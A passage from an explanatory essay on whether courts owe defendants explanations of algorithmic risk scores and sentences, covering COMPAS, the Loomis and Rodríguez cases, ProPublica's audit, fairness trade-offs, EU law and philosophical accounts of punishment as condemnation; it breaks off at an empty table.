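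The value of ten extra correct forecasts depends on which mistakes they prevent. Ryberg compares risk scores to Covid tests. A false positive kept someone at home for a few days, whereas a false negative could lead an infected person to go out and spread the virus. A less accurate test could therefore be better if it produced fewer false negatives.

The same is true in court. Imagine two tools that each assess 100 defendants, 40 of whom will reoffend:

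| | Wrongly called dangerous | Wrongly called safe | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Interpretable model | 8 | 24 | 68 |

The network is more accurate. But if the court jails everyone whom a tool calls dangerous, the interpretable model needlessly imprisons 12 fewer people than the network and leaves 14 more reoffenders free. It is the better tool if a needless prison term is more than 14/12, or about 1.2, times as bad as a missed reoffender. That is clearly true if the missed crimes are mostly shoplifting and the prison terms are long, but probably not if the crimes are rapes. Ryberg adds that a longer term based on a false alarm may exceed the most the offender could deserve for the crime, which many theories forbid, and that those theories have no precise account of where the limit lies.

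One reply on the defendant's behalf is that his loss is certain, while the public's is only possible. In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanović (2025) imagines lawyers making this reply for Mr Blue, an armed robber whom a board has refused parole on a program's recommendation. They say his extra years in prison will definitely happen, while the crime he might commit may never happen. Across many prisoners, however, the harm to the public is also predictable. If the program correctly gives 100 such prisoners a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, releasing them all will lead to about 60 of them offending again and harming real victims.

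Bracanović defends risk tools. His lawyers also complain that the program judged Mr Blue by comparing him with other people, as if the air force had estimated a pilot's weight from his height and build instead of weighing him. The analogy fails in an important respect, because no one can directly measure what someone will do in five years' time. A parole board that sets the program aside must also forecast what a prisoner will do, and it will rely on its experience of other prisoners.

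## Reasons as a means to correct errors, contest decisions and plan

Even an accurate system will send some people to prison needlessly, and they cannot tell from their scores that the scores are wrong. Knowing the reasons behind the scores might help them find out. It might also help people no court has judged yet, because they could try to avoid what they know will count against them.

Vredenburgh bases her case for a right to explanation on these practical uses. *The Right to Explanation* opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge and execute him a year later. He can't contest the decision, and he could not have avoided arrest by obeying rules he had never seen. Vredenburgh compares his situation to that of teachers in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a secret and complicated model to rate them. The city sacked some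 of those who scored badly, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why.

### Informed self-advocacy

Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

- Representation is having a say in what the rules are. People who think that courts shouldn't count leaving school early as a sign of risk can object only if they know that courts count it.
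- Accountability is being able to get a mistaken or unfair decision put right.
- Agency is being able to plan one's conduct around the rules.

Agency depends partly on accountability. A prisoner has little reason to spend three years on a course that the parole board favours if a clerk's error could cancel the benefit and the prisoner would be unable to correct it.

To get from these abilities to a right, Vredenburgh borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on what powerful people may do. Her argument, slightly condensed, is:

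1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Providing explanations does not cost anyone so much that they could reasonably object.
5. So decision-makers in these institutions must explain their decisions to the people affected.

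The argument applies to baffling bureaucracies as well as computers. Vredenburgh restricts it to institutions people can't avoid, because their officials can impose duties and penalties. These officials may have bad reasons or lack information that only the people below them have. A defendant can't go elsewhere, as someone who dislikes a company's secret rules often can.

Punishment seems to be the clearest case, since most people accept that a state may punish someone only if he had a fair chance to obey the law. A defender of COMPAS could answer that Loomis had this chance, because he knew that fleeing the police was a crime. That is a good answer about his conviction but a weaker one about the length of his sentence, which could depend partly on facts about his life that he had no reason to think a court would consider. Vredenburgh's argument about planning applies to sentencing only if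 people are entitled to foresee roughly how severely a court will punish them, as well as which acts it will punish.

The third premise says that people need explanations, and Vredenburgh defends it against the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the score alone. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone else in Behm's position would probably not have realised that a red score pointed to discrimination, because they wouldn't have known why the employers thought the test mattered.

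Vredenburgh concludes that people need a normative explanation of a decision, which gives the rule behind it and the main reasons for that rule. To plan, they also need a causal explanation of what generally helps people to satisfy the rule. A parole board might tell prisoners that it gives weight to their disciplinary records because people who break prison rules are more likely to break the conditions of their release. It might add that prisoners who finish drug treatment tend to have cleaner records. Vredenburgh doesn't think the board has to reveal its members' private motives or describe every step of a particular decision.

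#### Useless or too expensive

The fourth premise faces a dilemma because explanations seem to be either useless or impractical. A simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while most people who receive a detailed one will not understand it. Officials could write a separate explanation for each person, but this would take an enormous amount of work.

Vredenburgh answers that officials owe people a general description of the rules and free experts to help them use it. A general description is often enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government program for detecting welfare fraud spread each claimant's income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal work, so the program credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned nothing and sent them demands for money they didn't owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute the demands without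 knowing how the program had handled their own files.

The experts need not be expensive either, because someone who handles many cases learns how the institution works and can notice patterns that a single claimant would miss. When Indiana automated its welfare offices, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. In many countries, defendants already have a free defence lawyer who can serve as this kind of expert, so the fourth premise is easier to defend for criminal courts than for most institutions.

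Vredenburgh lets an institution explain a complex program with a simpler rule that roughly matches it, which leaves her open to Babic and Cohen's objection to post-hoc explanations. But for serious decisions that impose harms, the right she defends rules out opaque procedures if people have no chance to learn how to conform to the rules. A criminal sentence is such a decision, so her position on sentencing is close to Rudin's demand for interpretable models, but without Rudin's condition that they perform as well as opaque ones.

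### Knowing which facts will count

Loomis complained that COMPAS compared him with a group instead of judging him as an individual. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, thinks that the right to be treated as an individual doesn't forbid statistics. On her account, it requires the state to be able to justify the burdens of criminal law to each person who bears them, and an average benefit to the public isn't enough. She argues that police and courts may use a fact to predict crime only if it meets three conditions:

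- Control: people can deliberately change or avoid the fact.
- Transparency: people can know that it counts, and roughly how.
- Burdens: if using it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people must gain more from its use than they lose.

The points card described earlier fully meets the condition of transparency but still fails Jorgensen's test, because it counts being 23, which a man can't avoid, as well as breaching his supervision, which he can. She also objects to counting a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood, which people have little real chance of escaping.

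Louisiana's early-release law shows why control matters as well as transparency. ProPublica (2025) reported that the law lets an algorithm called TIGER bar thousands of prisoners from early release. Calvin Alexander, more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. According to ProPublica, TIGER does not count such efforts and relies on facts that prisoners can't change. Publishing its formula would let Alexander check that the facts about him were right, but it would give him nothing to work towards.

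A tool that met all of Jorgensen's conditions would probably be less accurate, because it couldn't use youth as a factor. She accepts that few uses of prediction in criminal law would meet them. Someone who gives more weight to preventing crime could reasonably reject the condition of control and keep the condition of transparency, which doesn't by itself reduce accuracy.

Jorgensen responds to the common argument for secrecy that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. This is a problem, Jorgensen argues, only if a fact used in the score is weakly connected to what it is supposed to predict, people can change it easily, and doing so doesn't affect their real risk. Applicants to American law schools who study for the entrance test improve their reasoning as well as their marks, so the schools lose nothing by announcing that the test counts.

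Some items on the COMPAS questionnaire are easier to manipulate than others. One asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage compared with others, and a defendant who knew that "very hard" raised his score could answer "easy" instead. But he can't lower his score by denying three convictions. The risk of manipulation is therefore hardly a reason to hide how much convictions count, though it is a reason to drop questions that people can answer falsely.

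Reasons also let people predict how a court will treat the next case. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a judge gives a burglar probation because he is the only carer of two young children. Her reason covers every burglar in that position, so she has committed herself, other things being equal, to treating the next one the same way. If she sends that burglar to prison, his lawyer can quote her earlier reason, and she must reconsider or explain how his case differs. Schauer also saw a drawback, because a judge who gives a reason commits herself in cases she hasn't imagined.

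A neural network's score doesn't commit anyone to deciding similar cases the same way. The network may give identical files identical scores, but no two offenders have identical files, and without a stated rule nobody can say which differences should matter. A language model can write a reason that covers other cases, but a lawyer can't count on the model to follow it next time. But if a judge adopts the reason as her own, the lawyer can hold her to it in later cases.

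### Glenn Rodríguez's score

According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because COMPAS had given him a high score. Rodríguez could see the tool's inputs and found an error in one of them. He couldn't show what difference the error had made, because the company treated the weights as its own property and he couldn't see them. He went back to the board the following year with the same score, and the board granted him parole despite it.

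Justice Bradley told Loomis that he could correct any wrong answers in his assessment. Rodríguez found such an error and still couldn't get his score changed. With a points card, he could have told the board how many points the wrong answer had added and whether he would otherwise have counted as low risk. Without the weights, the board couldn't tell whether the error was trivial or had changed the result.

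Rodríguez didn't need a full explanation to settle that, because somebody could have corrected the answer and rerun the program while keeping the formula secret. A right to a corrected score would be much easier to provide than a right to explanation. But with only that right, he would not have known which of his other answers were worth checking, and he could not have argued that the question deserved less weight.

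Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, goes further and argues that developers should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal proceedings. She says the privilege harms defendants and developers don't need it to protect their interests. A court can, for example, let the defence see a formula under an order not to share it, though developers have often refused disclosure even on those terms.

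A correct score might not have freed Rodríguez at the first hearing. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined transcripts of New York parole interviews. The board based its refusal at least partly on the original crime in 90 per cent of the sample, and on ill-defined worries about public safety in 40 per cent. It also turned down some people with low COMPAS scores. A prisoner can't change his original crime, so being told that it counted against him doesn't help him prepare for his next hearing. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reports that in some states he may wait up to 15 years for one.

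### A thousand sentences

An invented example shows how the chance to correct mistakes can make up for lower accuracy. Two courts each pass 1,000 sentences. One uses an opaque system, which gives defendants little to base an appeal on. The other uses a less accurate system that defendants can inspect.

| | Opaque system | Inspectable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences at first | 100 | 120 |
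| Share of these that appeals correct | 10% | 40% |
| Corrected | 10 | 48 |
| Still wrong | 90 | 72 |

The inspectable system makes 20 more mistakes than the opaque one but leaves 18 fewer people with a wrong sentence. It will leave fewer as long as appeals correct more than 25 per cent of its 120 mistakes, because correcting exactly 25 per cent would leave 90, the same number as the opaque system leaves.

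This calculation treats a corrected mistake as harmless, although the defendant may have spent a year in prison before the appeal court corrected it. Let *k* be the harm of a corrected mistake as a fraction of the harm of an uncorrected one. The total harm is then 90 + 10*k* for the opaque system and 72 + 48*k* for the inspectable one. These are equal when *k* is 18/38, or about 0.47, so the opaque system is better if an appeal usually comes too late to spare the defendant even half of the harm.

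Appeal courts can also replace a correct sentence with a wrong one. If being able to inspect the system led them to do this to just 18 of the 880 people it had sentenced correctly, the system's advantage would disappear. But the table counts each mistake separately, while one successful challenge to a faulty rule, like the one in Australia, can correct thousands of cases at once.

Nobody has measured the quantities in this example for criminal sentencing. Researchers can't count wrong sentences without a standard for right ones. They can count how often appeal courts change a sentence, but they can't work out from this what share of the mistakes the courts caught, how many correct sentences they made wrong, or how much an inspectable system would change either figure.

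*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which Rudin wrote with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, mentions documented cases in which people received COMPAS scores based on wrong criminal records and had no way to correct the errors after the decision. The article also describes an error in a transparent scoring system that led to the release of someone who then committed a murder. Even after decades of use, it is unclear how often such errors happen. A state that replaced COMPAS with a public points system could start to find out by recording how many defendants challenged their scores, and how many succeeded, before and after the change.

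### Doing without explanations

Some philosophers accept that people need protection from bad decisions but doubt that explanations are the way to provide it. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider several versions of a right to explanation, including the right to have a particular official decision explained and to get a higher-level account of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

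A defendant who can correct his file, appeal, and have a fresh hearing before a judge who hasn't seen his risk score may gain little from also getting an explanation. If a large neural network produced the score, there may be no explanation that is both true and simple enough for him to use. And if he suspects that the program is racially biased, a statistical test on thousands of cases will detect the bias far more reliably than thousands of individual explanations, since each explanation may look reasonable on its own.

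Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies that rest on social or natural science. A health ministry, for instance, can license a drug based on statistics that few patients could follow. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation could expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation.

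Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people often want explanations that automated systems can't give. To explain a decision, someone must identify facts that made a difference to it, which may be impossible with a complex system. People often also want to know why those facts counted. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask a program for its reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company that runs the program may have reasons, but it usually keeps them secret. She adds that a right to explanation would expose banks, schools, hospitals and other institutions to far more scrutiny than they faced when people made the decisions.

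That last point is weaker in criminal courts, where judges already have to give reasons, but her other two objections still apply. Taylor proposes judging automated systems by what they do instead. If a program consistently favours the rich or makes racist judicial practices worse, people have enough reason to act against it without knowing how it works.

### What ProPublica's audit found

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, the source of one of the Wisconsin court's warnings, is the best-known attempt to judge a risk score by its results. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, and kept only the pretrial scores. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) then checked more than 7,000 of these people for new charges within two years.

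Of the defendants COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61 per cent were arrested again. Of those it rated likely to commit violent crimes, only 20 per cent went on to do so. It was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it made different kinds of errors. It rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as likely to do so at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often gave low scores to white defendants who did reoffend.

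The reporters found this without seeing the formula. No defendant could have discovered it from his own score or an explanation of that score, so the audit strongly supports Taylor's view that people can criticise an opaque system by looking at its results.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a high score meant the same for both groups because Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, re-examined the data and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed 42 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 22 per cent of white defendants. But they thought it was much less clear that this made the program biased. ProPublica and Northpointe were using different definitions of fairness.

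Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues soon proved that no imperfect score can generally satisfy both definitions if the two groups reoffend at different rates. In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
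|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 24 |
| Flagged in total | 50 | 40 |
| Flagged by mistake | 20 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| Share of these flagged by mistake | 40% | about 27% |

A flag means the same in both groups, yet someone from Group A who would stay out of trouble is much more likely to be flagged. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

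share wrongly flagged = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the result must differ. To equalise the mistaken flags, the tool would have to flag a smaller share of Group A's reoffenders, or a flag would have to mean something different in each group. Publishing the formula would not remove this conflict. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and a defendant could reasonably ask for their reasons.

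Secrecy did more damage when the reporters tried to find out whether race itself affected the scores. Angwin and colleagues reported that, after allowing for criminal history, later offending, age and sex, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to receive a higher score for general reoffending. Their statistical model assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line, as Northpointe's documentation suggested. Rudin, Wang and Coker found evidence in the same data that the relationship wasn't linear. If a model handles age wrongly and one group is younger than the other, some of the effect of age can look like an effect of race. After subtracting what they thought was the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

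They couldn't confirm this either, because only the company knew the formula. The difference in mistaken flags doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption, so their criticism doesn't apply to that part of the audit. But they also found that a rule based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. The audit therefore showed that the disparity existed but not what caused it, and a remedy depends on the cause. If youth explains most of the gap, removing questions about poverty will do little to close it.

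### Why a defendant may still need reasons

An audit would not have helped Rodríguez, because his faulty score would have been one entry among thousands, and correcting it would hardly have changed the average. He needed to know whether there was a mistake in his own case.

Systems are also harder to judge by their results when they set sentences than when they make forecasts. An audit can show that Black offenders get longer sentences than white offenders with similar records, but not that six years was too long for a particular man. To contest that sentence, a critic can only examine the reasons for it and argue that they don't support six years. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and people's control over their own lives.

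Karlan and Kugelberg's point about rarity is also weaker than it looks. Many defendants who have a lawyer would have received the same verdict without one, but they still have a right to a lawyer because nobody can tell in advance whose verdict a lawyer will change, and the harm of going without one may be terrible. It is also hard to know how rare the cases where an explanation matters are, because a mistake that only an explanation would expose is unlikely to appear in anyone's figures if nobody provides one.

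Courts can choose which systems they use, so the claim that some explanations are impossible has limited force. If nobody can explain a neural network's score, a court can use a points card instead, which on present evidence would probably forecast almost as accurately. The claim is much stronger if neural networks turn out to be considerably more accurate.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) start from the decision-maker's duties rather than the explanation the person affected receives. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which involves duties about what to believe as well as how to act, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. For example, a judge who can't tell whether a score already reflects a defendant's sobriety may be unable to give that sobriety due weight, whether or not the defendant asks for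 an explanation.

These replies make a good case for a right to an explanation in criminal sentencing, where mistakes are grave, lawyers can use the explanation, and audits can't show whether an individual sentence was right. Courts would still need audits, because even a defendant who fully understands his own score may be unable to see a pattern across other defendants' scores. The replies don't establish a right to have every automated decision explained.

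### The legal right to an explanation

European Union law partly recognises such a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to explanation.

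The EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, report that the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works, mainly so that people can contest its decisions. The judges said that a complicated formula would not satisfy this right, because the person has to be able to understand the explanation, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Wisconsin justices decided Loomis's case without seeing the COMPAS formula.

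The ruling would probably not have helped Loomis if he had committed his crime in Austria. The GDPR right is limited to solely automated decisions, and Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that courts mostly use AI to assist judges. Sweden, for example, uses a tool called OxRec to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice extended the idea of an automated decision to include a score that someone else draws on strongly. By that reasoning, a score might count as an automated decision if the judge simply defers to it, but would not if she treats it as advice.

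Criminal cases pose a further obstacle because the GDPR does not apply when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process personal data to prosecute or punish crime. The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It restricts solely automated decisions and requires at least the possibility of human intervention, but its article on access to data omits the GDPR's right to information about the logic involved.

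Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more promising for defendants. It covers certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, so it can apply even when a human judge is involved. When it applies, a person seriously affected by the decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant could therefore find out that a judge had used a risk score and how it had influenced the judge's decision.

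It is less certain that he could find out how the system arrived at the score. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the legislation doesn't settle whether an explanation must cover the particular case or only the system in general, or whether it must accurately describe how the system works. A general explanation would not show someone in Rodríguez's position how the wrong answer had affected his score, and a plausible but inaccurate explanation could lead him to dispute the wrong fact.

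Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, also requires criminal courts across Europe to give reasons for their verdicts and disclose the relevant documents they hold. A defendant could argue that these duties include explaining how a program scored him, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law clarifying how they apply to courts that use AI.

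## Reasons as something owed to the offender and the public

Glenn Rodríguez needed the COMPAS weights because someone had made a mistake in his file. Explanations help people catch such mistakes and plan around the rules, but many philosophers think a court would owe an explanation for a sentence even if there were no mistakes and everyone knew the rules. They disagree about whether the court owes it to the offender or to the public.

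### An infallible system

Suppose a system always gives the just sentence, and everyone knows this. The state publishes the range of sentences for each crime, so people can plan around it. A woman robs a shop, a jury convicts her, and the system prints "26 months". Nobody can say why the sentence is 26 months rather than 18, and no appeal could produce a more just one. Has anything gone wrong?

In the example of an infallible system that never gives reasons, "just" must mean only that the kind of punishment and its length are right. If a sentence also had to be explained to be just, such a system couldn't be infallible, and the example would assume its own answer. Ryberg argued that nobody can look up the just sentence to check a system's output, so no court will ever face this case. Still, the example sets aside every argument for giving reasons that depends on the possibility of error.

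Some people will feel uneasy about the 26-month sentence, but their unease is weak evidence because it is hard to trust even an imaginary machine completely. Suppose instead that a human judge gives the same infallible sentences after thinking hard about each case, but never tells anyone her reasons. People who object only to the machine want a person to make the decision, while those who also object to the judge want an explanation.

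### Punishment as condemnation

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that the usual definition of punishment, as something unpleasant that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, also covers parking tickets. A parking ticket can cost more than a small criminal fine, but it carries no stigma. Feinberg thought the definition left out condemnation. He called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation", felt either by the authority or by the people in whose name it punishes.

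On Feinberg's view, a state that punishes a murderer disowns the murder, shows that it takes its laws seriously, and clears innocent people of blame. If it did nothing, it would seem to condone the murder. The amount of punishment matters too. Robert Nozick wrote that punishment shows criminals both that their act was wrong and how wrong it was.

Some philosophers want a sentence to do more than express condemnation. Antony Duff, in *In Defence of One Type of Retributivism*, describes a burglar sentenced to probation and community service. Duff thinks the court should use the sentence to make him hear the community's censure and to try to persuade him that he did wrong and needs to change. The sentence should also let him make amends, partly as a public apology, so that he and the people he wronged can live together as fellow citizens. The court may force him to hear this, but it must leave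 him free to reject it, because it is addressing a responsible person. Duff (2024), in *Communicative Theory*, distinguishes communication, a rational, two-way process, from mere expression.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, some of these theories treat the community as the main audience for condemnation, while others, like Duff's, treat the offender as the main audience. The public can see that the woman who got 26 months received more than a shoplifter would and conclude that the state takes robbery more seriously, but she needs to know more than that. Perhaps the system added eight months because she could see that the shopkeeper was frail. If nobody tells her, the sentence can't bring her to recognise this about what she did.

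Duff compares a court to a teacher who has real discussions with his students although he alone decides their marks. A mark of 52 without comments may be accurate, but the student learns little from it about what was wrong with her essay.

A bare number also hides how much of a sentence is censure. Courts lengthen some sentences because the crime was grave and others because they fear the offender will commit another. Duff thinks that force against someone who has already begun an attack respects him as an agent, since it responds to something he chose to do, whereas force against an attack he is only expected to make doesn't leave him free to decide against it. Guenther, in *Criminal Law, Crime and Punishment*, describes a similar worry behind theories of censure, that a state concerned only with prevention treats the offender as an object to be managed. A man who gets six years without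 reasons can't tell whether the court thinks his crime deserved six years, or thinks it deserved four and added two because he is dangerous. He might accept the first judgement and have good grounds to dispute the second.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In *Justice by Algorithm*, the philosopher Isaac Taylor (not the Taylor who questions the right to explanation) applies the idea of condemnation to sentencing programs. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers all the relevant factors and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR. The program is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, so any objection to Joe must concern something other than his results.

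Isaac Taylor's argument, rearranged into steps, is:

1. A sentence should publicly condemn the offence, to a degree that matches how wrong it was.
2. A sentence does this only if someone who can speak for the community is its author.
3. To be the author, a person must control what the sentence is, which takes both the power to decide and the willingness to use it.
4. Joe has the power to overrule ProTRACTOR but is never willing to use it.
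5. So Joe condemns nobody, and his sentences express condemnation only if somebody else who can speak for the community controls them.

People can accept the first step without thinking that condemnation justifies punishment. Critics of Feinberg say that prison is too harsh a way to express condemnation when a public statement would be enough. Isaac Taylor replies that if something else justifies prison, such as preventing crime, the condemnation that comes with passing sentence is still welcome and adds no suffering that needs its own justification. He thinks victims stand to benefit most, because their self-respect can depend on seeing that their community takes their rights seriously.

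The second and third steps concern whose decision a sentence is, not who deserves blame for it. If Joe knowingly relied on a bad program, people could blame him. But if ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, and Joe did not share it, the biased sentences would not reflect his values. People could ask him to justify his choice to follow the program, but it would make little sense to ask him why one burglar got three years and another got two.

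#### Meaningful public control

Somebody other than the judge might be the decision's author. In debates about weapons that select their own targets, many people demand "meaningful human control". They accept that designers and regulators may exercise some of that control long before a commander uses the weapon. Isaac Taylor considers three versions of this demand for sentencing.

He settles on the principle that "public agents must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions". A public agent is someone who acts for the political community and stays in line with its values, such as a judge, a legislator or an official who designs a sentencing program. He does not require that judges in particular have this control, because they may be unable to understand a complex program, and even if they do, they may trust it too readily. Requiring only that some human has control would be too weak,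 because a programmer at a private company has no standing to condemn anybody on the community's behalf.

Courts could use a program under this principle, but its makers would have to accept some limits:

- The designers must be able to answer for what it recommends. If they use machine learning, they may need techniques that show them how the program reaches its results.
- If a company builds the program, people accountable to the public must specify closely what it should do. If they can't, a government agency should build it.
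- Onlookers must be able to see what sentences people get and infer how strongly each one condemns the crime, though they may not need to know the program in detail.

A company that built a sentencing program privately and in secret, as Northpointe built COMPAS, would break at least the second of these limits. Thomsen's handwritten rules could meet all three if a public body wrote them.

### Guidelines, mandatory terms and juries

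Judges often pass sentences that they haven't fully weighed, so it is worth checking whether those sentences also fail to condemn anyone.

Sentencing guidelines leave judges some discretion. Isaac Taylor points out that a judge who follows them still has to decide whether something counts as a mitigating factor and choose a sentence within the permitted range. Mandatory sentences leave less discretion. In England, a judge must give every adult murderer a life sentence, although she usually decides the minimum time he will serve. Even if she thinks a life sentence is too severe for a particular man, it would be odd to say that it condemns nothing. Parliament has condemned murder, and the judge announces the condemnation, much as a government spokeswoman can condemn an invasion in words that she didn't write and doesn't believe.

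So a sentence can condemn someone even though the judge never weighed it. This is consistent with Isaac Taylor's principle, which allows legislators to be the authors. But the objection to Joe then depends on who, if anyone, chose ProTRACTOR's rules. If officials wrote them, Joe speaks for those officials. If a neural network learned them from old cases, nobody decided that a victim's frailty should add eight months, so Joe has no author to speak for.

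On Feinberg's view, a sentence could arguably express condemnation even if no person chose it. He called punishment a *conventional* device, and conventions can carry meaning whatever an individual official thinks. A flag at half-mast expresses mourning even if a timer lowers it. Similarly, if everyone knows that ProTRACTOR gives longer sentences for worse crimes, the public will still take a long sentence to mean that the crime was a bad one. But somebody decided whose death the flag should mark. With an opaque system, the legislature has decided that robbers deserve condemnation in general, but no one has decided what made this robbery worse than another. The sentence therefore still expresses much of the condemnation, without that detail.

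Juries are a test case for the link between condemnation and reasons, because English and American jurors announce a verdict without explaining it. In Texas a defendant can also choose to have the jury set his sentence, which it does without explanation. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that a fair trial doesn't require jurors to give reasons, as long as the accused and the public can understand the verdict. The court still ruled for Taxquet, because the questions put to his jury were too vague for him to see why it had convicted him.

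Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, thinks jurors give a verdict its legitimacy by working through their doubts and accepting responsibility for imposing punishment. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so they are a real and fallible version of the silent judge. Isaac Taylor can accept them, since people who speak for the community have weighed the case. His argument therefore mostly supports requiring a human author for the decision, and gives only limited support to requiring explanations. Duff's account supports explanations more strongly, because an offender can hardly answer a censure when nobody has told her what it is for.

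### Reasons and public power

A sentence is also an exercise of power, whatever it expresses. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He argues:

1. People may normally exercise power over others only if they stay within proper limits and procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (authority).
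2. They meet these two conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they do.
3. Members of the community can find this out only if those in power can explain how they make their decisions, including how they use computer systems.
4. So those who use such systems to exercise power must be able to explain them.

To support the second step, Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She is a constable, but nobody can confirm it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

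Lazar thinks that someone who receives the right decision often has no valid complaint about how officials reached it, but that everyone else does, because officials have used the community's power in a way the community could not check. The public might therefore have a stronger complaint about the woman's unexplained 26-month sentence than she has.

In the original example, however, everyone knows that the system's sentences are just. Lazar would reply that people also need to know how officials reach decisions and who gave them the authority to make them. He compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a man who makes every decision by his horoscope and, by chance, does very well. The man runs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is persuasive largely because the man is just lucky. Someone who follows an adviser she knows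 to be infallible is more like a patient with a superb doctor, and many people would say that such a patient is still in charge of her life. Lazar's conclusion could still be right, since he claims only that a community governs itself less than it otherwise would.

He has a better answer when the system is merely accurate. Patients may reasonably choose an unexplained treatment over a less effective one that doctors understand. But treatments can be tested in clinical trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. Sentences can't be tested this way, and a defendant and the state often want different things.

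#### Public reason

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure reached a similar conclusion from John Rawls's idea of public reason. Citizens of a free country disagree deeply about religion and morality, so Rawls thought the state should justify its use of power with reasons that people of different outlooks could accept. Maclure inferred that the law should require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify any decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

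If a court gave a robber six extra months because her victim was on his way home from church, she or any other citizen could object that the state shouldn't rank victims by religion. They can't make that objection if they see only the total sentence. Maclure thinks courts and other institutions can also supply justifications, through procedures such as hearings and reviews, so engineers don't have to solve this by building programs that people can read.

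Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is wary of explanations that tell people what would have changed their result. She imagines a child protection program that tells parents what to do to get their child back. This gives the parents more power to get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over them, because they must follow instructions they can't question. Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system to the public instead.

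| Whose view | What someone must explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|
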